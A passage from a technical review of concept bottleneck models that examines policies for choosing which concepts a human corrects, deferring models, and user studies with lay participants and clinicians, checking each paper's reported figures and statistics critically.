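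CooP's published formula measures the effect by averaging the label's probability over the two possible answers and comparing that average with the current value, so a rise and a fall can cancel out. For spurs, the average is 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.44, which is only 0.01 away from the current 0.45, although either answer would change the label's probability by about 0.12 or more. The version in the table avoids this problem by averaging the sizes of the changes.

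### How much a good choice helps

All the comparisons in this section simulate the person's answers or take them from stored annotations. CooP beat every fixed order of questions on birds, chest X-rays and knees, but the size of its advantage is unclear because, for performance after five questions, the paper's abstract gives 5–10% and its results section gives 20–25%. Fewer than 240 bird photographs were enough to tune CooP to its best performance. A competing method that learned which questions to ask by trial and error did slightly better than CooP on knees after the first few questions, but no better than random choice on chest X-rays.

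Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared six policies for choosing which concept to correct. On bird images, a perfect expert had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when the most uncertain came first. The advantage was smaller when the expert corrected related concepts together. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the better policy. Correcting by group is closer to real use, since someone who says what colour a wing is has answered every question about wing colour.

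On the skin photographs in SkinCon, "largest expected effect" was the best usable policy, but it beat random choice by less than the best policy had on birds. The error was still around 29% after the expert had corrected every concept. When Shin and colleagues trained the two parts of the model sequentially or jointly, corrections made the diagnoses worse whichever policy they used. A good order of questions can't help if true answers make the label predictor less accurate, so a developer should check for this before choosing a policy.

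Computing a score rarely takes long enough to justify choosing a simpler policy. "Largest expected effect" needs 2k + 2 runs of the label predictor for k concepts. For 48 skin findings that is 98 runs, which take far less time than a dermatologist needs to check one finding. How a department divides its effort between patients probably matters more. Shin and colleagues found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when they were pooled across a batch of images than when every image got the same number. A radiologist with time for 300 checks on 100 films would then make ten on a difficult film and none on an easy one.

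### Training a model to expect corrections

A policy works on a finished model, but one can also train the model to make better use of the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argued that models respond unpredictably to corrections because nothing in their training rewards them for responding well. Their model, IntCEM, is a concept embedding model that learns its policy together with everything else. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

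1. The program corrects a random quarter of the concepts, on average.
2. The policy chooses up to six more concepts, one at a time, and the program enters their true values.
3. The policy pays a penalty whenever it departs from the choice of the hindsight policy Skyline, which needs the correct label. The label is known during training, so the finished policy can do without it.
4. The label predictor pays a penalty for mistakes before and after these corrections. With T corrections, a mistake afterwards counts 1.1^T times as much, or 1.77 times for six.

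Before any corrections, IntCEM was about as accurate as an ordinary concept embedding model on birds (78.0% against 79.0%) and more accurate on photographs of celebrities (38.1% against 31.0%). Correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised its accuracy by about 10% on both. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts did better than the ordinary model with concepts chosen by Skyline. Most of the benefit therefore came from how IntCEM used the corrections rather than from the choice of concepts. Its learned policy for choosing concepts was still at least as good as CooP and ran up to twice as fast.

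The gain makes the concept predictions shown to the clinician less accurate. When the researchers put the most weight on fast improvement from a few corrections, the AUROC for bird concepts was 89.6%, compared with 94.5% for the ordinary model. They also detected more leakage. None of their five tasks was medical.

Every correction in this training was accurate, so the model learned to rely on corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore responds more strongly to any correction, including a malicious one, and suggest that future work account for human uncertainty. A radiologist's mistake would presumably also affect such a model more than it would affect an ordinary one.

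### When the clinician can't answer either

Asking about the most uncertain concept first assumes that the person can see what the model can't. In one of CooP's published examples, the method chooses to ask about the colour under a bird's tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which are closed. A person looking at the same photograph couldn't answer these questions reliably, though the paper presents them as a strength because a fixed order would have asked about parts that are already visible. The simulated user could answer them because the CUB answers are majority votes for the whole species, so another photograph with an open wing supplies the shape. Some of CooP's gains on birds therefore probably come from questions that no real user could answer.

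In the chest X-ray test, the researchers removed doubt in another way, by counting every "uncertain" mark as negative. The simulated radiologist therefore firmly answers "absent" for findings that the real one was unsure about.

When the person checking a concept answers "can't tell", the software should keep the model's estimate rather than enter zero. Shin and colleagues took bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly and entered zero for each hidden body part. The error rose to more than seven times its original level.

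A forced answer can also be worse than no answer. By the earlier Brier calculation, a forced answer from a radiologist who is right 60% of the time has an expected error of 0.40. A calibrated model that gives sclerosis a probability of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, so using her answer instead would, on average, make the concept value less accurate. The table shows how accurate a forced answer must be to improve on the model's estimate.

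| Model's probability | Its expected squared error | Accuracy a forced answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Above 75% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | Above 84% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | Above 91% |

If she could enter 60% instead, the error would be 0.24, slightly lower than the model's. Uncertain interventions therefore reduce the harm from a badly chosen question, though answering it still wastes her time.

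A better policy would consider the radiologist's likely accuracy before asking her. In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) scored concepts by the confidence of the person making the correction, as well as by the model's uncertainty and the concept's importance. They took the confidence scores from CUB annotators' ratings of each attribute, on a four-step scale from "not visible" to "definitely visible". Corrections chosen with all three scores improved accuracy the most. These ratings already existed for every attribute, but in practice a radiologist would have to look at a finding to rate how well she can see it, and she might as well then say whether it is there. To save her time, the software would have to predict her confidence from the image or from her past answers.

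### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) uses past answers to predict whether a person is likely to be right. It builds on "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning in which a model learns which cases to hand to a human. For each concept, a deferring CBM can choose "defer" as well as the usual "present" or "absent". If it defers, the person's answer becomes the value of that concept. The label predictor then uses the combined human and machine answers, and it can also defer, in which case the person names the diagnosis.

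The ideal training objective counts mistakes. For each concept and each label, the system pays

```
model answers:  0 if the model is right,   1 if it is wrong
model defers:   λ if the person is right,  λ + 1 if the person is wrong
```

Here λ is the cost of asking. Suppose the model's preferred answer is right with probability m and the person is right with probability r on similar images. Answering costs 1 − m on average and deferring costs λ + 1 − r, so the model should defer when r − λ is greater than m. With invented accuracies for the radiologist and λ = 0.10, the knee example comes out like this:

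| Finding | Model right (m) | Radiologist right (r) | r − λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 80% | 95% | 85% | Defer |
| Joint space narrowing | 90% | 95% | 85% | Keep the model's answer |
| Sclerosis | 50% | 55% | 45% | Keep the model's answer |

"Most uncertain first" would have selected the sclerosis for her to check. The deferral rule skips it because she is hardly better than chance at judging it. The rule also skips the narrowing, where she is more accurate than the model but not by enough to justify asking her.

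No practical algorithm can minimise a count of mistakes directly, so Pugnana and colleagues train on a smooth substitute. If Ψ(k) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to option k, the loss for one concept is

```
Ψ(true value)
  + (1 − λ) · Ψ(defer)                       if the person was right
  + λ · [ Ψ("present") + Ψ("absent") ]       if the person was wrong
```

The first term of the loss rewards the right answer. The second raises the probability of deferring to the person on images where they were right, and the third lowers it on images where they were wrong. The researchers prove that, under suitable conditions, a solution that minimizes this loss also minimizes the number of mistakes. The proof requires training the concept and label parts independently and giving each concept its own predictor with no shared parameters. To get around the restriction on shared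 parameters, they first train a shared image encoder and then freeze it.

This objective gives every concept error the same weight, whether the finding barely affects the diagnosis or decides it, so the method leaves out the "expected effect" part of CooP. Giving important concepts more weight in the sum could restore it.

For every training image, the system needs the true value of each concept and the answer a particular radiologist gave. It can then learn that she is reliable on spurs but not on sclerosis, or reliable only on well-exposed films. It doesn't use her stated confidence, so an answer of "present" counts the same whether she was certain or guessing. When the system defers to her, it always accepts her answer.

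### Results with simulated experts

Pugnana and colleagues tested the model on three datasets, in which the expert had different weaknesses. On artificial data, they simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Under the rule above, with no penalty for asking, the model should defer to the 60% expert only when its own answer has less than a 60% chance of being right. On CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday images, real people had labelled each image's category, and a program gave perfect answers about the concepts. On CUB, a program always gave the right species but made mistakes about concepts. It drew those mistakes at random according to how unsure the original annotators had said they were, but the model never received these confidence ratings.

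With a perfect expert on the artificial data, the result depended almost entirely on λ. Below 0.05, the model deferred every label to the expert, so the system's perfect accuracy came entirely from the expert. At λ = 0.05, the model answered about 30% of the labels itself, and at 0.15, it answered about 83%. Accuracy fell as the model deferred less, but it stayed above that of a CBM that couldn't defer.

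The benefit is clearest on CIFAR-10H, where the concept list is too short to distinguish a deer from a cat even if every concept is corrected.

| Model on CIFAR-10H | Accuracy when asking is free |
|---|---|
| Can defer concepts only | 90.7% |
| Can defer the label only | 91.9% |
| Can defer both | 98.4% |
| Network without concepts, can defer the label | 94.7% |

The model that could defer both still answered 82% of the labels itself. At λ = 0.5 its accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the 87.8% of the network without concepts. The 98.4% figure also depends on the person making no mistakes about concepts.

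CUB is the more relevant test for clinicians because its concept answers contain errors based on real human doubt. Once there was a realistic penalty for asking, a model that could defer only the species did as well on CUB as one that could also defer concepts. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that there is nothing to gain from handing concepts to someone who may get them wrong. That seems too general, since even an unreliable person can be better than the model on some concepts, but it does match the CUB results.

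Deferral could still help on individual images. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to a simulated person, including the colour of the underparts, which were partly hidden by grass. The simulated person got some of them wrong, but the answers still changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

The preprint's phrase "at the cost of deferring more to humans" fits these results better than the conference abstract, where Pugnana and colleagues write that the models perform well "by deferring only when needed". The accuracy they report is that of the model and the person combined, because it includes every label the person supplied. When the model defers a diagnosis, the patient gets the clinician's unaided answer, so the system's high score doesn't show that the clinician became more accurate.

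### Whether software may reject a clinician's correction

In an ordinary CBM, the clinician decides what to change, and the model uses her corrections. A deferring CBM uses her answers only for the concepts it has deferred. If she notices a spur that the model has confidently marked absent, she has no way to correct it. Pugnana and colleagues see this design as progress because other methods depend on experts noticing the model's mistakes by themselves. A developer could add a button that overrides the model, but the proof would no longer cover the combined system.

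The argument for letting software reject corrections is that some of them do harm. In the simulation by Skirzyński and colleagues, an expert who was right 80% of the time lost more than half the benefit of correcting a standard CBM. *DeCoDe* (2025) criticises treating a human as the safe fallback, since people differ in expertise and in how well they know a task. It proposes a system that uses the concepts to choose between the model alone, the person alone and a joint decision, so that users can see the reason for the choice.

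The first objection to choosing readers by their individual accuracy is the amount of data required. If a radiologist's true accuracy on one finding is 80%, estimating it to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 of her answers, each with a trustworthy reference. Estimating how often she catches a finding that appears on 2% of films, to the same precision at the same 80% rate, would take about 3,000 films. A hospital would have to repeat this for every reader, and again when a reader gains experience or the scanner changes. A doctor on her first day would have no record. Pugnana and colleagues consider only one expert and assume that asking about a finding is as burdensome as asking for the diagnosis.

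The reference is a more serious problem because it is often another reader's opinion. In the breast ultrasound study, for example, the two radiologists agreed only weakly on posterior features. If the first radiologist's annotations count as the truth, the software will learn that the second is often wrong. It will then use its own answer, which it learned from the first, even on images where the second is right, and a larger training set would make it more confident in doing so.

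A record of past accuracy also can't show when a usually unreliable reader has good evidence. Suppose a radiologist is certain on 60 of 100 films and right on 57 of them (95%), and unsure on the other 40 and right on 22 (55%). The model is right 85% of the time on both kinds of film. The model is more accurate overall, 85% to 79%, but the radiologist is more accurate on the films where they are certain.

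| Whose answer the software uses | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the radiologist's | 79 |
| Always the model's | 85 |
| The radiologist's when she is certain, otherwise the model's | 91 |

If her certainty comes from something visible, such as a large spur, a deferring CBM could learn to recognise those films and do about as well. If it comes from examining the patient or seeing last year's X-ray, the image doesn't show it, and a system that relies on her record would ignore her on all 100 films.

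A clinician can state her confidence only after she has looked, so past accuracy is better suited to choosing what to ask her, and stated confidence to deciding how much weight to give her answer. None of the methods described here uses both in this way. Doing so would require her stated confidence to be reasonably well calibrated, and researchers have hardly measured such calibration for clinical findings.

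Rejecting a clinician's correction also removes the main reason for building a CBM, because she can no longer see how her finding would affect the diagnosis. She can still overrule the final diagnosis, as she could with any classifier. The risk of wrongly rejecting a correction is greatest for unusual patients, since the model's estimate and the record of her accuracy are both based on ordinary ones.

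Software can flag a correction it rates as unlikely without discarding it. It could accept the radiologist's answer that a spur is present, then show her the diagnosis with and without the spur and the model's probability for it, which was only 2%. If the two diagnoses would lead to different treatment, it could suggest a second reader. This takes more time than silently rejecting the correction, and she may still insist on a mistake, but it gives her a chance to notice it. For a medical system, this seems the better default until someone has tested rejection with clinicians whose answers can be checked against something other than a colleague's opinion.

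## Controlled experiments with lay participants

In most tests so far, a program entered the corrections and researchers then measured the model's accuracy. To find out whether a CBM makes people more accurate, researchers have to give the full model to some people and less help to others, then compare their answers. Bogani and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with emails and birds, and an earlier one used the card game Blackjack.

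### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues recruited people in the UK through Prolific and analysed the answers of 705 of them. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 participants judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected participants to be familiar with emails but to find concepts such as "time pressure" or "operational tone" debatable. They expected the birds to be unfamiliar, but with concepts anyone could look for, such as a "striped chest". Each model used six concepts, three supporting each answer.

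The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions:

- **No support:** participants saw only the email or photograph.
- **Label-only support:** they also saw the model's answer.
- **Visible concepts:** they saw the answer and six boxes, blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the others.
- **Editable concepts:** they could also click a box to switch it on or off, and the model's answer updated.

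Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of them, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 80%. The instructions warned that the model made mistakes, and the five most accurate participants in each condition won £5.

Some design choices made the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use. The researchers removed senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts. They used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird, so nobody had to judge a hidden feature. They also renamed some concepts. The bird model had learned "brown crown" and the colour of the nape (the back of the neck), but participants saw "crested head", defined as a small tuft of feathers, and "warm-coloured eyebrow". Anyone who corrected those two concepts was therefore judging slightly different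 features from the ones the model had learned.

Participants could click a box to reverse the model's judgement but not to confirm it. The model gave each concept a value from −1 to 1. If a stripe had a value of −0.5, one click set it to 1 and a second click restored −0.5. A participant who was certain about a stripe that the model had only weakly detected could not raise its value. The boxes also didn't show how strongly the model had detected a concept, so the same pattern of blue and grey boxes could produce different answers.

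### Accuracy in the four conditions

| | No support | Label only | Visible concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below .05. Bogani and colleagues adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons they made. For emails, label-only support (p = .043), visible concepts (p < .001) and editable concepts (p = .002) were all significantly better than no support. For sparrows, visible concepts (p = .016) and editable concepts (p = .005) were significantly better than no support, but label-only support was not (p = .512).

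In direct comparisons on the sparrow task, neither editable concepts (p = .637) nor visible concepts (p = 1) significantly beat label-only support. For emails, the three kinds of support did not differ significantly overall either.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. For sparrows, the reported odds ratio implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 10 for editable concepts over label-only support (not adjusted for multiple comparisons). The best groups scored only 2 or 3 points more than they would have by copying the model.

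People tend to follow the model when it is wrong, which is part of the difficulty. On the emails it misclassified, participants with label-only support were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who could see the concepts (p = .047). This is the clearest evidence in either study that concepts help people notice a mistake, but the effect did not recur in the sparrow study. The reported averages there imply that, on the misclassified photographs, people were right about 69% of the time without support, 55% with label-only support, 50% with visible concepts and 60% with editable concepts. None of these differences was significant, and only four photographs in the pool were misclassified.

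### How much a perfect correction could have gained

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts helped less with emails because the task was familiar and the concepts were open to interpretation. Their supplement points to another possible reason, which is that the email model had almost nothing to gain from corrections. They gave each label predictor the annotated concepts instead of the model's own:

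| | Model's own concepts | Annotated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 92.3% | 93% |
| Sparrows | 81.4% | 100% |

Even a perfect expert would have improved the email model by less than one point, because the six email concepts don't contain enough information to classify the remaining emails correctly, at least with a linear label predictor. For sparrows, perfect corrections were certain to give 100% accuracy, because the researchers had picked six concepts on which CUB's lists for the two species differ.

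These figures come from the full test sets, and corrections could have mattered more for the 30 emails in the experiment. Still, the two tasks differ in how much a correction can achieve, how familiar they are, and how debatable their concepts are, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Leaving out the people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 who never edited in the sparrow task, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for label-only support (p = .049). The paper's conclusion that editing can improve on a model without visible concepts depends on this result.

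Leaving out the participants who did not click boxes undoes the random assignment. People who click boxes may also look at the photographs more carefully and might have done better in any condition. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, but nobody could identify them because that group had nothing to click. The analysis therefore compares the more active two-thirds of one group with the whole of another.

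The reported figures imply that the 30 non-editors were right about 77% of the time. If the least engaged 35% of the label-only group scored 74%, the others must have scored about 82% for the group to average 79%, and the advantage of editing would shrink from 7 points to 4. The 74% is hypothetical, but even a small difference in engagement would make a p-value of .049 non-significant.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the result, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because leaving out non-editors in the email study did not produce a comparable improvement. However, the email result did move in the same direction. The table shows the odds of a right answer with editable concepts divided by the odds with label-only support, so 1 means no difference.

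| | All participants | Editors only | p-value, editors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.15 | 1.41 | .257 |
| Sparrows | 1.39 | 1.89 | .049 |

Removing non-editors raised the ratio by about a fifth for emails and a third for sparrows. Extra care could also matter more with sparrows, where participants had to study unfamiliar details. The reply makes self-selection only slightly less likely as a complete explanation.

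Comparing answers by the same people gives better evidence. Participants were right on 88% of the sparrow photographs for which they edited a concept and on 79% of the others (p < .001). Among participants who made any edits, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high when they had edited a concept, after adjusting for differences between people and between photographs. A person's general motivation can't explain this, but attention varies from one photograph to the next, and people may edit mostly when they can see the bird's features clearly, which would help them identify it anyway. For emails, accuracy was about the same with an edit (82%) as without one (83%).

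Researchers could avoid the problem by making the boxes editable on a random half of the photographs and asking everyone to check every box. Even in the favourable analysis, which excludes the non-editors, the editable group was not significantly more accurate than the group with visible concepts (p = .710), so the analysis does not show that editing adds anything to seeing the concepts.

The analysis also provides little evidence about whether editing helps people catch the model's mistakes. Bogani and colleagues explain the rise to 86% mainly by greater resistance to the model's errors, because editors were right on 65% of the misclassified photographs, compared with 60% for the whole editable group. But editors' advantage over the label-only group was significant only on photographs that the model got right (91% against 85%, p = .031). Those photographs account for about 5 of the 7 percentage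 points between the two groups. Checking the concepts may have reassured people who would otherwise have overruled a correct answer.

The sparrow study had another selection problem. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed one, 130 were in the no-support condition and only 9 in the editable condition. The researchers suspect that people without support were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions. To refill the groups, they assigned the last 151 participants to particular conditions instead of at random. They report that using only the first 400 gives the same results. If the checks removed careless people, most came from the no-support group, so the benefit of concepts over no support may be larger than it looks.

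### When people edited

Participants were more likely to change a concept when the model had it wrong. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. They therefore left at least two-thirds of the model's concept errors in place, unlike the perfect expert in simulations.

Because most concepts are right to begin with, even a low rate of mistaken edits adds up. Suppose that one of the six concepts is wrong for each item:

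```
Sparrows:  wrong concepts edited   1 × 0.33 = 0.33 per photograph
           right concepts edited   5 × 0.05 = 0.25 per photograph

Emails:    wrong concepts edited   1 × 0.22 = 0.22 per email
           right concepts edited   5 × 0.09 = 0.45 per email
```

On this assumption, 57% of the edited sparrow concepts had been wrong, but only a third of the edited email concepts. Some of the other edits were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to see how the answer would change. Others may reflect reasonable disagreement. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. Language models produced the original email annotations, so a participant who edited a concept such as "operational tone" when it already matched the annotation may have had good reason to.

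The number of edits also varied widely among participants in the editable condition, with an average of 9.6 over ten photographs and a standard deviation of 11.0, so a few people made a large share of the edits.

### Confidence and trust

After each answer, participants rated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6. For emails, confidence did not differ between conditions. For sparrows, the median was 4 with editable concepts and 3 without support (p = .025), and no other difference was significant. The researchers compared only confidence levels and did not test whether people were more often right when they felt sure, so the increase could be either an improvement or overconfidence. The ratings also cover only the final answer, not how certain participants were about individual concepts such as a striped chest.

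An eight-question survey found no significant difference in overall trust between the three groups that used a model. With non-editors left out, answers to one question differed in both studies: editors agreed less than the label-only group that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". On a seven-point scale, the median was 3.5 for editors and 4 for the label-only group in the email study, and 4 and 5 in the sparrow study. The statement was true, since the model was right on 80% of items and unaided participants on 73% to 76%. Seeing the model's concept errors may have made editors underrate it, although people who were sceptical from the start may also have edited more.

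Concept errors can also make people reject a correct label. Bogani and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of the sparrow photographs that the model classified correctly. As the number of wrong concepts rose, people who could only see the concepts became less likely to follow the model's answer, while people who could edit them did not. The two trends differed significantly (p = .042), but neither was significant by itself, and no photograph in the analysis had more than two errors. If the result holds up, one benefit of editing is that people don't dismiss a whole prediction because of one visible mistake.

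*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier bird-classification experiment in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, participants who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse later without the AI. A CBM that often gets findings wrong could affect clinicians in the same way, and trainees might be more vulnerable than specialists.

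### Blackjack with sliders

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of Blackjack each. They played the first game alone and the other 14 with a CBM that suggested a move, such as taking another card or stopping, based on a picture of the cards. The concepts described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers counted a move as accurate if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the score.

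The experiment had eight groups of 13 people. Four groups used an accurate model and four used an inaccurate one. The researchers made the inaccurate model by training it on cards whose aces and sevens had an unusual design, then giving it standard cards. With each model, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third also had a slider for each concept, and a fourth had the sliders and shading that showed which parts of the picture had influenced the model.

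According to the paper's methods section, the accurate model chose the right move 98.9% of the time and the inaccurate one 81.3%. The results section compares participants with models that are 99.8% and 96.4% accurate, which appear to be the models' accuracies on concepts. The discrepancy matters most for the inaccurate model, because every group using it did far worse than the model alone if its accuracy is taken as 96.4%, but some did slightly better if it is taken as 81.3%.

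The sliders ran from 0 to 1, and moving one immediately updated the suggested move. Furby and colleagues divided the edits into two categories:

- **Error correction:** the participant changed a concept only once for that hand and set it to 0.1 or less, or to 0.9 or more.
- **Feature adjustment:** any other edit, including repeated changes to the same concept and any value between 0.1 and 0.9.

Of the 243 edits, 83 were error corrections, meant to capture people fixing a mistake, and 160 were feature adjustments, meant to capture people who were unsure or wanted to see how the model reacted. Error corrections made up 45% of edits with the inaccurate model and 13% with the accurate one, as one would expect if people were responding to real mistakes. Participants edited less over time when the model had the concepts right, but kept making about two edits per hand when it had them wrong. Only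 29 edits changed the suggested move.

### Whether concepts and edits improved play

| What participants had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and shading, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and shading, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

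People chose better moves when they were shown the concepts (p = .042), but this was a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .08, so the evidence is weak. The effect was in the same direction as in the sparrow study, where showing the concepts was also slightly better than showing the label alone.

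Editing had no significant effect on accuracy. Furby and colleagues compared participants who edited with those who had no sliders (p = .27) and with those who had sliders but did not use them (p = .195). The paper's summary rows give 83.3% for editors and 84.7% for non-editors, but all four groups of editors scored above 83.3%, so the rows are probably swapped.

Comparing people who used the sliders with people who didn't has the same self-selection problem as the sparrow study. Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders ever moved one. Among the 13 people who had the inaccurate model and sliders without shading, those who moved a slider beat those who didn't by almost 9 points, but 13 people is a small sample. A fairer comparison is between everyone who had sliders and the group that could only see the concepts. With the accurate model, both slider groups did worse on average than the concepts-only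 group. With the inaccurate model, the slider group without shading did about as well as the concepts-only group or a little worse, depending on how many of its members edited, and the slider group with shading did better.

Even the best group with the accurate model reached only 91.0%, well below the model's own 98.9%. These players would have done better by copying every suggestion, as would many people who work with a good model but don't know how good it is.

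The experiment also measured the model's accuracy after real people had edited it. Edits raised or maintained the inaccurate model's accuracy. They reduced the accurate model's accuracy, slightly after the first few edits and then sharply, though few people made enough edits to reach the sharp drop. An accurate model has more room to get worse than to improve, and some participants moved sliders only to see what would happen. The gains simulated with perfect corrections don't carry over to such users.

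Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Participants chose a move the model had suggested 86.7% of the time in games with edits and 77.1% in games without, and the researchers warn that editing can lead to over-trust. But editing a concept can also change the model's suggestion. A player who has already decided to stop can move a slider until the suggestion becomes "stand", and her move then counts as agreement. Agreement with the model's original suggestion was almost the same with and without edits (76.7% and 77.1%), so at least part of the increase came from edits that brought the model's suggestions closer to the players' choices.

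Participants' ratings of the explanations differed little between groups. With the accurate model, people who saw the concepts gave an average rating of 0.78 out of 1, and people who saw no explanation gave 0.74.

### How the designs compare

| | Emails and sparrows | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Participants per group | About 85 to 95 | 13 |
| Unaided comparison | Separate groups | One opening game per person |
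| Accuracy of the model | 80% on the chosen items | 98.9% or 81.3% |
| How people edited | On/off boxes | Sliders from 0 to 1 |
| Share who edited | About 65% | 44% |
| Editable concepts better than visible ones? | Not significantly | No significant effect of edits |

The larger study, by Bogani and colleagues, provides stronger evidence on whether support helps, because the Blackjack players' unaided score of 74.4% comes from one game, played before they had any practice. The Blackjack experiment better shows how the model's accuracy affects the value of editing, because it varied that accuracy while keeping the task the same, whereas Bogani and colleagues always used a model that was right 80% of the time.

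People can contribute more to some concepts than to others. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommendation system whose users improved its recommendations by 20% to 47% by editing concept values. Those users presumably knew their own interests better than the system did. Blackjack players could read the cards with certainty, but they might not know how the model used them, and an accurate model had nearly always identified the cards correctly already. Clinicians, by contrast, may know more than the model about a finding and still be unsure of it.

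### The missing test of stated probabilities

Neither experiment tested whether people do better by stating a probability than by answering "present" or "absent". Bogani and colleagues allowed only on/off edits, arguing that intermediate values would be harder to interpret and that a partly present striped chest could seem counterintuitive. Participants might well take a probability of 0.6 to mean that the chest is 60% striped, when it would express doubt about whether the chest is striped.

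The Blackjack sliders accepted intermediate values, but every group that could edit had sliders, so there was no group with on/off controls for comparison. The edit categories also don't show which edits expressed uncertainty. If a player set a slider to 0.6 because she was unsure, the researchers counted it as a feature adjustment, just as they did if she dragged it back and forth out of curiosity. Players also had little to be unsure about, since they could read the value of any card they could see.

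A proper test would randomly assign participants to either tick on/off boxes or enter probabilities, using concepts people are often unsure about. It would also need a model that handles intermediate values well and participants who know that the number means their certainty. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in participants' accuracy from 83% to 86%, it would need about 230 people per group, each judging ten items, even if each person's answers were independent. Entering probabilities could easily have a smaller effect, because it matters only for the concepts people are unsure about.

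## Studies with clinicians

Clinicians know the clinical findings in their field better than lay participants know bird markings, so their corrections could be more useful. But most studies that include clinicians are small, and in some, the clinicians never used the model to make a diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues gave dermatologists the same kind of sliders they gave their Blackjack players. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave eye doctors a list of findings with adjustable scores (*A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*). In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists saw an AI's diagnosis with an explanation. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*) and Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026, *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines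 for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*) each had one radiologist score a model's explanations.

| Images | Clinicians | Cases | What they could do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 12 | 10 | Edit concepts | Sliders with and without shading |
| Eye tumours | 8 | Probably 58 | See ten concepts and adjust their scores | Their own earlier answers without the model |
| Magnified skin images | 76 | 16 | See explanations | AI without explanations |
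| Chest X-rays | 1 | 60 | Score explanations | Other explanation methods |
| Breast ultrasound and mammograms | 1 | 20 | Score explanations | Other models |

None of the five compared clinicians who could state a probability for a finding with clinicians who had to answer "present" or "absent".

In some papers, the "clinician" is a program. *NeRD* (2026) has an experiment called "Clinician Intervention" in which a program replaced the model's wrong skin findings with stored annotations, about 2.3 per image, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. The program corrected only images that the model had misdiagnosed, so it couldn't turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. A real dermatologist wouldn't know which images those were. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulates a radiologist in a similar way, with AUROC gains ranging from 0.011 for breast masses to 0.139 for lung nodules,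 and leaves tests with real radiologists to future work.

### Dermatologists with sliders

Furby and colleagues recruited 12 doctors (consultants and trainees) with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor looked at ten SkinCon photographs and decided whether the lesion in each was a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The researchers chose these two conditions because they look clearly different, which partly made up for giving participants only one photograph of each lesion and no patient history.

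The CBM predicted 22 of SkinCon's concepts and used them to predict whether a lesion was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only seven of the ten images in the study. Every participant had a slider for each concept, and half also saw shading over the parts of the photograph that had influenced the model.

Seven people made 93 edits, spread over 32 of the 120 readings. Two of them made almost 60 of those edits.

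| | People | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited at least one concept | 7 | 55 of 70 | 78.6% |
| Never edited | 5 | 39 of 50 | 78.0% |

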